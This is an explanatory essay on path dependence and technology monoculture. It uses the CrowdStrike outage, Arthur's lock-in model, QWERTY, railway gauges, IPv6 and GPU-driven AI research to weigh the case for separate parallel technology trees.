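# Path dependence, technology monoculture and the case for parallel technology trees

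## What is the case for parallel technology trees?

Most of the world's computers depend on a few processor types, operating systems and cloud providers, partly because each became more useful as more people adopted it. In the alternative, parallel technology trees, several groups develop computing or another technology separately and come to depend on different things. Supporters say that separate groups might find good designs that a single line of work would miss, and that a fault in one line would leave the others running.

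A software failure in July 2024 shows the appeal of parallel technology trees. CrowdStrike, a Texas cybersecurity company, sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all those running Windows, but they belonged to enterprises that run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. China was largely unaffected. According to the BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown*, this was because hardly anyone there used CrowdStrike, and the outages that did occur were mainly at foreign firms, such as international hotel chains that could not check guests in.

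China escaped the outage because its companies typically buy security software from domestic suppliers such as Tencent and 360. Politics had a good deal to do with that, since both governments had been pressing companies to use home-grown technology. The rest of China's computing was not separate from the world's. NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024) puts Windows at about 87% of personal computer shipments in mainland China, against 79% in the rest of the world. Using different security software protected Chinese firms from this fault, but it would not have helped them if the fault had been in Windows itself.

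### The vocabulary of the argument

A *technology ecosystem* is a set of technologies, suppliers, skills and standards that depend on one another. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, grew into one. System/360 was an architecture, the basic plan of a computing system, including how it represents data and which instructions it runs. According to The Chip Letter, a newsletter on computing history, IBM used this architecture across machines of many sizes and prices and promised that future models would run existing programs. A customer who had paid for programs therefore had a strong reason to buy another IBM machine.

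A *technology tree* is the order in which technologies build on earlier ones. A web browser presupposes network protocols, and these presuppose digital computers.

*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the QWERTY keyboard as a standard, though disputed, example. Its designers meant it partly to reduce jamming in an early typewriter that soon went out of use, but people still type on it. Path dependence can end in *lock-in*, where each user would be worse off switching from the dominant technology alone, even if all would gain by switching together. Cloud computing customers face a milder form of lock-in. *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack*, an article in Tech Policy Press, points out that a company changing provider must reconfigure its data and edit entire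 code bases. Its engineers have also usually trained on only one of the two providers' systems.

A *monoculture* is wide reliance on one design, product or supplier, so that one flaw reaches everyone who uses it. Windows on the desktop is the usual example. The danger is *common-mode failure*, in which several systems fail together from one shared cause. A firm may keep a backup server, but if both servers run the same program, an input that crashes one will crash the other too. The security specialist Dan Geer put the point strongly: "Only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure; all other failures are merely local tragedies" (quoted by the blogger hmelman, 2014).

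*Convergence*, in which separate developers arrive at similar designs without copying, counts against the whole case for parallel technology trees. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers secretly worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976 without knowing of that work.

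### Four claims

The case for parallel trees rests on four claims, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

1. Early accidents fix which design wins.
2. Ecosystems that develop apart settle on different designs.
3. Different designs do not all fail together.
4. The gain from variety exceeds the cost of duplicated work and lost exchange.

The claim about accidents comes from economics, where W. Brian Arthur showed with a simple model that when a technology improves or gains value with each new user, a small early lead can become permanent, whichever technology has it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can see ahead. If a rival design would clearly be better for everyone in the end, its owner can sell it below cost at first, win the early users and recover the money later. An inferior technology should therefore stay dominant only where replacing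 it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Puffert, who sets out both sides, replies that foresight is poorest for new products in untested markets, which is where the theory applies. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, the design in use is usually about as good as anyone could have got, and a second ecosystem would usually cost a great deal without producing a much better one.

Separate ecosystems might not diverge even if accidents do shape technology. Accidents might settle small matters, such as the order of letters on a keyboard, while physics and common needs settle the large ones. Kevin Kelly argues for something close to this in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He points out that technologies appeared in a similar order on different continents in ancient times, when there was little or no contact between them, and that most inventions were made independently by more than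 one person. The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from biology. Stephen Jay Gould held that if one could rewind the history of life and run it again, evolution would take a radically different course. Matt Clancy considers whether the same is true of technology in his essay *Are Technologies Inevitable*.

The physicist Michael Nielsen leans towards Gould's side. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the tree of science and technology is probably much larger than people realise, that most of it will never be explored by anyone, and that different civilisations might end up in different parts of it. He was talking about aliens and called this speculation. One of his examples of a deep idea that lay hidden for decades was public-key cryptography, but two groups reached it independently within a few years of each other, which fits poorly with his view. Nielsen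 allows that progress may be more or less predetermined in the lower, relatively simple parts of the tree, so the disagreement is partly about how far up the tree computing is. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, thinks the historical record already favours more branches. In *No True Scotland*, he argues that surprising divergences among premodern societies should count as evidence, because no principled line separates "real" technological civilisations from the rest. This is a fair reason not to exclude that evidence, but it leaves open how much it can show about processors.

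Part of the case for using different designs is that they are less likely to fail together, but how much less likely depends on how correlated their failures are. Suppose each of two systems fails on a given day with probability *p* = 1/1000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability *p*², or one in a million. If the failures have a correlation *r*, the probability becomes *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*). A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about eleven in a million, and a correlation of 1, which is what two copies of the same program have on the same input, raises it to one in a thousand. The designs therefore have to differ in the places where they break, and nobody can know those places in advance.

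Parallel technology trees also cost more. Two ecosystems need two sets of engineers, tools, factories and training courses, and neither benefits from the other's improvements while they stay separate. Ethan Zuckerman, writing about the outage in Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* (2024), quotes the infrastructure writer Deb Chachra: "Making systems resilient is fundamentally at odds with optimization." Zuckerman takes this as a reason to give up some efficiency in systems that society cannot do without, but someone who thought the loss of efficiency too great could use the same point to argue against parallel trees.

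### Better designs and survival

Finding better designs and surviving a flaw are separate benefits that call for different kinds of diversity. The policy researcher Andy Stirling divided diversity into three properties, which *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact* adopts and defines. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly things are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) notes that scholars have no agreed way of combining these into a single measure. A call for "more diversity" in computing is therefore ambiguous.

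For discovery, disparity matters most. Ten companies making slight variations on the same processor will not find a fundamentally different way to compute, while one small group with an odd idea might. The group's number of customers hardly matters, because everyone else can adopt the idea if it turns out to be good. The variety that produced it may well disappear once they do.

Survival depends much more on balance, because a flaw can reach only the machines that share the flawed design. Prospect puts Windows on roughly 73% of the world's desktop computers, so a fault in Windows could in principle stop nearly three quarters of them. Three unrelated systems with equal shares would limit the damage from any one flaw to a third. Ten systems would be no improvement on the present if one of them still had 73%. The designs need not be very interesting, either. In 2006 Microsoft announced a change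 to Windows Vista that would make copies of the same program differ from one another, so that an attack built for one copy might fail on the next. Geer, who had spent years warning about Windows, told CIO Insight (*IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006) that Microsoft's direction gave him a sense of "total vindication." This sort of variety can slow a worm, though no one would expect it to lead to a better operating system.

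The two benefits also depend on different claims. The argument for better designs requires the claims about accident and divergence to be true, but it doesn't depend on whether designs fail together. The argument for survival holds even if the dominant design is the best available, provided that the other designs in use have different flaws.

Contact between ecosystems also affects the two benefits differently. In the podcast interview, Nielsen's host, Dwarkesh Patel, inferred that civilisations with different technologies would gain a great deal from trade. Nielsen partly agreed, saying that ideas travel easily but manufacturing capacity does not. On this view, a separate line of development is valuable when its results reach other people, so isolation can be useful for a while but is wasteful if it never ends. For survival, however, contact is a risk, because borrowed code brings its flaws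 with it, and two ecosystems that trade freely for long enough may end up with the same weak points.

### The comparison with crops

Writers on computer security took the word "monoculture" from farming. *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Bruce Schneier and others, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. It said the reasons for avoiding a monoculture in operating systems were "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming," in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EDRi. Schneier's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) used the Irish potato famine as its example.

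The southern corn leaf blight of 1970 is a better comparison, because agronomists measured it and because the weakness was hidden in a component. To make hybrid maize seed, growers must stop some plants from pollinating themselves, which used to mean removing the tassels by hand. From the early 1960s seed companies avoided this work by using a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which leaves the plant without working pollen. (Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus.) *The Corn Blight Problem*, Bauer's Purdue University report for NASA, estimates that 85 to 90% of the maize American farmers grew in 1970 carried the trait. When breeders introduced it, nobody knew that it also made plants unusually vulnerable to a fungus. A new strain of that fungus spread from Florida in late February to Minnesota by late August. The national harvest was about 700 million bushels, or roughly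 15%, below the forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought accounts for some of the shortfall. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) puts the loss from the blight at about 16%, or some $8 billion in today's money.

Farmers did not think they were all planting the same thing, because seed came under many brand names. *Hybrid Seeds in History and Historiography* quotes the seed industry critic Pat Mooney, who complained in 1979 that these names had "disguised the fundamental genetic uniformity" of the seed. Computing has the same problem whenever competing products contain the same part.

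Balint-Kurti and Pataky say the blight does not prove that uniformity was a mistake. They regard the epidemic as an unlucky consequence of a sensible improvement in seed production, and they note that it lasted a single year. A farmer might reasonably accept one bad harvest in return for a decade of cheaper seed. Bauer's account supports their view that the epidemic was unlucky, since an epidemic needs a susceptible plant, a virulent pathogen and suitable weather all at once. But it also gives some reason for unease, because cool, dry weather was the main thing that kept the disease mild in 1971, when farmers were still planting a good deal of susceptible seed.

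The comparison with software breaks down in several places. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) points out that "Computers are not potatoes." Programmers can repair software and send the fix everywhere within hours, whereas resistant seed has to grow before anyone can plant it. Vista showed that a manufacturer can make copies of one program differ, which no farmer can do to a field of identical plants. But speed also does harm. The fungus took about six months to cross the country, while CrowdStrike's update reached its 8.5 million machines in hours. Some repairs are also slow to apply. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* described CrowdStrike's fix as almost too simple, but unless a firm's staff could automate the job, they had to apply it by hand, one computer at a time.

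The maize comparison holds up better for hardware. A software patch can sometimes work around a flaw in a processor, but when it cannot, the owners must wait for a factory to make new chips, much as farmers waited for seed in 1970. That seed was the older kind, with normal cytoplasm, which the industry had mostly stopped using. The industry could return to it because some growers had kept using it.

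## How can a technology win without being the best?

The claim that early accidents decide which design wins rests largely on a model that W. Brian Arthur developed in the early 1980s. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side happens to get well ahead, joining it is safer, and soon everyone drives there. The winning side can't be predicted from the drivers' preferences, and a dog running into the road might settle it. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The Economic Journal published it as Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

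### Arthur's two technologies

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People replace their old equipment one at a time, as it wears out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They all know exactly what each technology currently offers. An observer knows everything except the order in which people will choose. This order stands for all the small historical events that no economist could include in a model.

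| | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| S-type | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, aR is larger than bR, and bS is larger than aS. The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds. If both are positive, adoption has increasing returns.

What happens next depends only on A's lead, d = nA − nB. While the lead is small, R-types take A and S-types take B, so d follows a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal probability. Once d rises above (bS − aS)/s, the advantage of A's extra users outweighs the S-types' preference for B. Everyone then chooses A, and its lead can only grow. B wins in the same way if d falls below (bR − aR)/r. Mathematicians call these thresholds absorbing barriers because the walk never comes back after crossing one. It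 is certain to cross one eventually.

Suppose R-type buyers initially value technology A at 10 points and B at 5, S-type buyers value them the other way round, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 2 points to its value. A lead of two buyers adds 4 points, which isn't enough to change anyone's choice. A lead of three adds 6, so every later buyer chooses the leading technology. With no initial lead, each technology wins half the time. Lock-in takes nine buyers on average, though a quarter of the time it takes only three. It takes longer when each buyer adds less value. In the numbers that Puffert adapts from Arthur, the lead must pass 20, and lock-in takes 441 buyers on average, because the average wait grows with the square of the lead required.

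The barriers need not be equally far away. If the upper one is at nS and the lower one at nR, the probability that A wins from a lead of x is (x − nR)/(nS − nR). Each step is equally likely to go up or down, so A's chance at any position is the average of its chances at the two neighbouring positions, and it must therefore rise in equal steps from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With barriers at +4 and −2, which means that S-types are more attached to B than R-types are to A, A wins from zero one time in three. If the first buyer happens to be an R-type, A's chance rises to a half. (*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model in this way, prints the formula the wrong way round, so that A's chances would fall as its lead grew.)

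Without increasing returns, the order of arrival hardly matters. If r and s are zero, everyone follows their own preference. The lead still wanders, but its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of buyers. After 10,000 buyers it is about 100, or 1% of the market, and the shares approach a half each. If r and s are negative, each purchase makes a technology less attractive to the next buyer, as with hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. When one technology gets too far ahead, both types of buyer choose the other, which shrinks the lead. A small subsidy can shift such a market at any time, but under increasing returns it has no effect once the market has locked in, because the gap between the technologies widens with every purchase.

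Increasing returns do not always produce a single winner. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market indefinitely if the improvements eventually run out. Scott Page, a political scientist and economist, goes further in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (2005), arguing that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. He puts more weight on constraints of money, space and time, which mean that choosing one option shuts out the others. Arthur's model includes such a constraint, since each person can use only one technology.

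### How a worse technology can win

In the model so far, neither technology is better, since some people prefer A and others prefer B. To show that a worse technology can win, Arthur used a second version in which everybody has the same tastes but the technologies improve at different rates. In Puffert's table of this version, A is worth 10 points to its first buyer and gains 1 point for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Either would be worth 13 after thirty adoptions, but after ninety B would be worth 31 and A only 19. The first buyer nevertheless chooses A, which makes A still better for the second buyer, and nobody ever buys B. Accounts of path dependence often combine the two versions and say that an accident left people with a bad technology, but chance affects the outcome only in the first version, and a worse technology wins only in the second.

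Keeping markets separate, as parallel technology trees would, helps only if chance affects which technology wins. Suppose, in an example that is not Arthur's, that one of two designs is worse and each isolated market has a probability of 1/2 of locking in to it. Three isolated markets will all do so with probability 1/8. Otherwise, at least one has the better design, which the others can examine, though they would still have to pay to switch. In Arthur's second version, all three markets choose A, so keeping them apart gains nothing. Chance does matter in some real markets. In the Music Lab experiment, for example, separate groups of listeners made different songs popular.

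A patient seller could also save B by subsidizing its early buyers. B needs twenty buyers before it is worth as much as A is with none. Its owner would have to make up a gap of 6 points for the first buyer, a little less for the second, and so on, for a total of 63 points. With ninety users, B would be worth 21 points more than A, and the owner could recover the money from a few customers. This example illustrates Liebowitz and Margolis's objection. Arthur ruled this out by assuming that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, which suits a railway gauge or a keyboard layout much better than a video recorder.

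### QWERTY

The economic historian Paul David supplied the theory's most famous example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which named three conditions that together caused the typewriter market to lock in to the QWERTY keyboard. The parts of the system had to match, since a typist's training was useful only on the right keyboard (*technical interrelatedness*). The whole system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it (*economies of scale*). And typists could not easily undo what they had learned (*quasi-irreversibility of investment*). A processor type with a large stock of programs written for it meets the same conditions.

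Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, built a typewriter that struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the print. If a typebar jammed, each keystroke printed the same letter until someone lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce jams, which led to the QWERTY layout, and Remington, the arms manufacturer, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon offered typewriters without typebars, and some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, which put ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words in a single row.

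Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers developed it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. People who learned it could find more machines to use, and offices that bought QWERTY machines could find more typists. By then, manufacturers could change their key layouts cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

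David's further claim, that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system", has not lasted well. He based it on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, which he said showed that retraining a group of typists would pay for itself within ten days of their returning to full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and the ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Puffert, who is more sympathetic to David, reports that the studies they relied on give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6%, and that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. Puffert also accepts that switching would cost more than it gained.

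The economist Neil Kay has questioned whether the QWERTY layout was an accident. On Sholes's machine the typebars hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars tended to jam when a typist struck one straight after the other. Kay's *QWERTY and the search for optimality* reports that, in typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, this would happen 146 times with the QWERTY layout and 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout. Kay concludes that QWERTY was a deliberate design, and close to the best anyone could have managed at the time. Galbraith and Kay (2025) continue to defend this view in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, though Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, had treated similar evidence as strong support for David and Arthur.

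Both readings can be right, because they concern different periods. Good design explains why Sholes put the letters where they are, but not why people still use that arrangement on devices with no typebars to jam. David's account of typists and offices is still the best available explanation for that. But if Dvorak is only a few per cent faster, QWERTY is a better example of how a choice can persist than of the harm this can do.

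### Was it a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis thought that economists were using "path dependence" with three different meanings. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they illustrated these meanings with VHS's victory over Betamax as the format for home video recorders.

- *First-degree* path dependence would mean that the formats were equally good and luck picked VHS. The choice had lasting effects, but nobody lost by it.
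- *Second-degree* path dependence would mean that Betamax turned out later to be better, but that nobody could have known this when VHS was winning. People may regret the result, though they chose sensibly on what they knew.
- *Third-degree* path dependence would mean that people knew, or could have found out, that Betamax was better, and had some workable way of getting it at a cost below the benefit, and still ended up with VHS.

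Only third-degree path dependence implies an avoidable error, since in the other cases there was either nothing better to choose or no way of knowing about it. Liebowitz and Margolis think it must be rare, since correcting such an error usually pays. (They also think that VHS deserved to win, chiefly because its tapes played for longer.)

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that if everyone would still gain after paying all the costs of a move, rational people would already have moved, so almost no case can meet the definition of the third degree. The definition also treats the cost of escape as fixed, when an earlier and better choice might have avoided it. For David, a system locks in when it settles into a state, good or bad, that it cannot leave without an outside shock.

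The case for parallel trees needs only second-degree path dependence, not third-degree, because if nobody can know in advance which design will turn out better, a second line of development is one way to find out. Robin Cowan, whose work both sides of the dispute discuss, comes close to making this argument. In Cowan's model, each trial of a technology improves it and also reveals something about how good it is, so a market can stop trying the alternatives too soon. Liebowitz and Margolis count this as third-degree because a planner could in principle pay for more trials. Cowan argued that something similar happened with nuclear power. Engineers adapted the light-water reactor from submarines, Cold War politics hurried it into civilian use, and later experience with it made it the rational choice, although other designs might have been better with equal development. Those designs never received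 equal development, so it is hard to say how much was lost.

### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railways offer a longer record, in which different regions did choose separately. George Stephenson gave the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, a gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches because the coal tramways where he had learned the trade used it. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson's gauge is now used on over half of the world's railways. Puffert reports that many engineers would choose a broader gauge if they were starting afresh, but do not think the improvement would justify the cost of conversion.

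New railway lines normally copied the gauge of the lines they joined, so increasing returns were strong within a region and weak between regions that had little traffic with each other. As a result, North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Some of this variety arose because, from the late 1830s, several regions chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful locomotives. Changes in locomotive design soon removed most of the advantage, but the regions still had to pay to move goods and passengers between lines of different gauges.

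Lock-in ended in many places. North American companies settled on one standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because some had merged into larger systems and the rest cooperated. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century and gave it up in 1892. Spain has not converted, because doing so would cost an estimated $5 billion. In every case Puffert knows of, the gauge that replaced the others was one of the earliest. So regions have left their own standard to join a larger network, but none of these cases is an example of a network moving to a newer and better design.

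Britain's small coal wagons are a less well-known case, but the best candidate for a costly, avoidable error. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in very small wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. The railways did not replace the old wagons because the law obliged them to carry them or pay compensation, and because the savings would have been small until most of them had gone. The problem disappeared soon after the state nationalised the coal and rail industries. Puffert calls this a strong example of inefficiency, but hesitates to call it third-degree path dependence because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules sooner.

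### Experiments with competing platforms

In historical cases, people can always dispute whether the losing technology was better. Experimenters can avoid this by deciding in advance which option is better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, did so with 80 people in groups of four, who chose repeatedly between two platforms. Players earned more when more people of the opposite type were on their platform, much as sellers want to be where the buyers are. Each contest lasted 15 rounds, and for the first five only one platform was open, usually the worse one. HKUST, Hossain's university, reports that the better platform had 90% of the market four rounds after it opened, even when it charged more for entry. Across sixty contests, no group got stuck on the worse platform. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* concluded that economists should probably abandon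 the theory that people get stuck this way, except perhaps in the case of languages.

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012) and got the same result, but it disappeared when they changed one number in each payoff table. According to the published version, *Platform selection in the lab* (2014), they raised what players earned on the worse platform when both players of the opposite type were there and their own competitor was not. The payoff went from 13 points to 24 in one game and from 11 to 22 in the other. In theory this should have made no difference, because the competitor would do better to switch to the worse platform too, so the situation cannot last. In practice, players kept trying for the higher payoff. In the first game, the better platform's share stayed below 30% over the last ten rounds, whereas with the original payoffs it had stayed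 above 80% from early on.

The groups in the altered games still never settled on the worse platform, and 27% of players changed their choice from one round to the next in the final contest, against 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland, however, found an effect that Hossain and Morgan had not. Starting with the worse platform made players less likely to choose the better one later, by about 9 percentage points with the original payoffs and 11 with the altered ones, though the 9-point estimate is less certain.

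The two experiments suggest that a head start is not enough to keep a worse product on top when people can see which product is better and are free to switch. They also show that, even under these conditions, a market can fail to agree on the better product if some people stand to earn a great deal while the others are out of step. But neither experiment tests the theory where it is most plausible. The players could see the payoff tables, so they did not have to discover which platform was better. They could also switch every round, which leaves out David's condition that investments be hard to undo. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* similarly criticizes earlier studies for ignoring people's attachment to whatever they already use, although it predicts that new business models will eventually break most lock-ins.

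A later experiment, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin, 2016), restored irreversible choices. It tested a model in which people cannot switch back and do not know how much the others want to switch. Followers behaved much as the model predicted, and others' earlier choices strongly influenced them. But people were more reluctant to go first than the model predicted, which suggests that a group could stay with an old technology even if most of its members would privately prefer the new one.

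## How far has lock-in narrowed the choices in computing?

The causes of lock-in differ between the layers of a computer system. The lowest layer is the *instruction set*, the list of basic operations that a type of processor can carry out. Programmers mostly write in human-readable languages, and a program called a compiler translates their text into instructions for one type of processor. Software companies usually sell only the compiled version, so a customer who switches to a different type of processor cannot run the program and lacks the text needed to compile a new version.

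Skills and tools also lock firms in. Programmers learn one company's tools and depend on libraries, collections of ready-made code that are often tuned for particular chips. A firm can still switch suppliers on its own if it pays to retrain people and rewrite code. But a new *protocol*, the set of rules computers follow to exchange data, is useless until the computers at the other end use it too, so a firm cannot make that change alone.

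### How compatibility became the product

According to IBM's history of System/360, customers who bought a new computer before 1964 generally had to scrap their old programs and start again. IBM itself sold several lines of computers that could not run each other's software. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) specified that a valid program that ran on one model of the new line would run on any other with at least the same storage, devices and optional features, as long as its logic did not depend on running time. The six models covered a fiftyfold range in performance. Programmers could treat them as the same machine, even though the smallest moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64.

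This promise did not extend to IBM's earlier computers. O'Reilly's *Case Study*, an extract from a book by Brooks, describes dropping the old lines as the boldest decision of the project, because rivals could now offer IBM's customers machines that still ran the old programs. The Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360* puts the cost of development at twice IBM's 1962 revenue of $2.5 billion. IBM earned this back many times over, and in 1989 products that used the architecture and its extensions still brought in more than half of the company's revenue.

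Customers were paying for compatibility, which also limited IBM's own choices. A history from the University of Auckland reports that IBM meant to replace System/360 with a completely different architecture, but that its success forced the company to keep its mainframes compatible. IBM did later sell the System/3, a smaller machine with a different design, so History of Computer Communications' *The IBM System/360 and the Third Generation of Computing* overstates the constraint when it claims that IBM could never again introduce an incompatible computer. Compatibility also let in competitors. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left to found a company whose mainframes ran IBM's software, so customers who were tied to the design could still switch suppliers.

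The designers of IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, considered 6-bit characters, which were familiar and suited existing equipment. They chose 8 bits, partly because 8 bits can hold two decimal digits and business records contained far more digits than letters. Few programs now store numbers that way, but almost every computer still uses the 8-bit byte. The choice also left room for larger alphabets, and it is hard to name anyone who has lost by it, so this is at most first-degree path dependence.

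Short memory addresses did more harm. System/360 used 24-bit addresses, enough for about 16.8 million bytes of memory, but stored each one in a 32-bit word. *Architecture of the IBM System/370* (Case and Padegs, 1978) explains that operating systems and compiled programs used the eight spare bits for other purposes. When memory became cheap and IBM wanted longer addresses, those programs needed extensive changes. IBM's engineers had known in 1962 that parts of the design would not extend, but decided that the immediate cost of fixing this mattered more. That resembles third-degree path dependence on a small scale, because the engineers knew of the better option and could have built it. At 1962 memory prices, though, they may well have been right to save the money.

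### The move to IPv6

Every device on the internet needs an address. IPv4, the older of the two main protocols, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By 1990 engineers could see that this was too few, and in 1998 they published the first complete specification of a replacement, IPv6, which uses 128-bit addresses. The switch is still about half complete.

Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, recalls that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, began with a protocol that allowed only 256 addresses. On 1 January 1983 its operators shut down every machine and restarted it with the protocols that the internet still uses. They could make the change in a day because the network was small and under one authority, whereas nobody can give such an order to the whole internet today. A computer with only IPv6 also cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so anyone who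 adopts IPv6 has to keep running IPv4 until everybody else has moved.

Everyone had a reason to wait for others to adopt IPv6 first. According to *The IPv6 transition* (2024) from APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, application writers saw no point in supporting IPv6 before computers did, computer makers saw none before internet providers did, and providers saw none while no applications used it. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* (1995) describes this kind of lock-in as a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a state in which nobody can do better by changing course alone.

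Makers of operating systems were the first to support IPv6, but early adopters were scattered, so engineers devised automatic ways of carrying IPv6 traffic inside IPv4. One of these, 6to4, failed in 20 to 30% of attempts, and another, Teredo, in about 40%. Many people blamed IPv6 itself for the failures. Meanwhile, network operators found that many devices could share one IPv4 address through network address translation (NAT), which any network could install without waiting for others. By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion addresses, and the resale price of an address was steady at $30 to $40, which suggests that nobody urgently needed more.

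On 28 March 2026, for the first time, more than half of Google's users reached it over IPv6. Ford's *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (2026) puts the share at 50.10%, with France at 73% and Spain at 10%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure, 42%, because it weights each country by its number of internet users. W3Techs' *IPv6 popularity broken down by Ranking* finds IPv6 on 31.5% of all sites and 44% of the top million. APNIC's straight-line projection of the trend in IPv6 use since 2020 reaches 100% only in late 2045.

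The quickest adopters are often newcomers. Reliance Jio, which built a large mobile network in India, had no existing investment in IPv4 to protect, whereas established providers had already paid for equipment that worked. Jio also found IPv6 cheaper to run.

The original choice of 32-bit addresses is a case of second-degree path dependence, since 4.3 billion addresses looked ample in 1983. The slow replacement comes closer to the third degree than anything else in this section, because everyone concerned knew about the better protocol and had access to it. But no one could ever really coordinate a move, and address sharing made it easy to delay. APNIC asks why anybody should want to restore a unique address for every device if the internet can do without one for thirty years. The loss is then mostly the cost of running two protocols and the extra software that address sharing requires.

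### Chips, software and the transformer

AI is the most important current example. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, spends most of its time multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. An ordinary processor does a few operations at a time, in whatever order a program needs. A graphics processor (GPU) does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, because drawing a picture means repeating a calculation for every pixel. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, but GPUs happened to suit neural networks very well.

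The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out at first because ordinary processors were too slow. Researchers had worked out the main methods for training them decades before they became useful, and many people took the delay as a failure of the idea. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

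Hooker worries that as hardware is specialised for ideas that have already succeeded, different ideas become harder to try. Capsule networks, for example, are image-recognition models designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs, because some of their steps are not plain matrix multiplication. A chip that suited them would take two or three years and tens of millions of dollars to develop. Nobody is likely to pay that much for an unproven idea, and it is hard to prove the idea without the chip.

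Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, tied AI research more closely to its chips with CUDA, a system for programming them. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) describes how CUDA turned chips made for graphics into general parallel processors. CUDA belongs to Nvidia, so code written directly in it has to be converted to run on other companies' chips. AI researchers built their libraries on CUDA, which made Nvidia's chips the convenient choice for later researchers.

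The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, fits this hardware closely. It calculates how much each word in a text should influence every other word, using large matrix multiplications that a GPU can run in parallel. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares it with graph neural networks, which pass information only along the links of a network, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. A transformer is mathematically a graph network in which every word links to every other word. Graph networks that skip most of these links are orders of magnitude slower to train on current chips, even though they should need less computation. This is because GPUs handle full tables of numbers much better than scattered ones.

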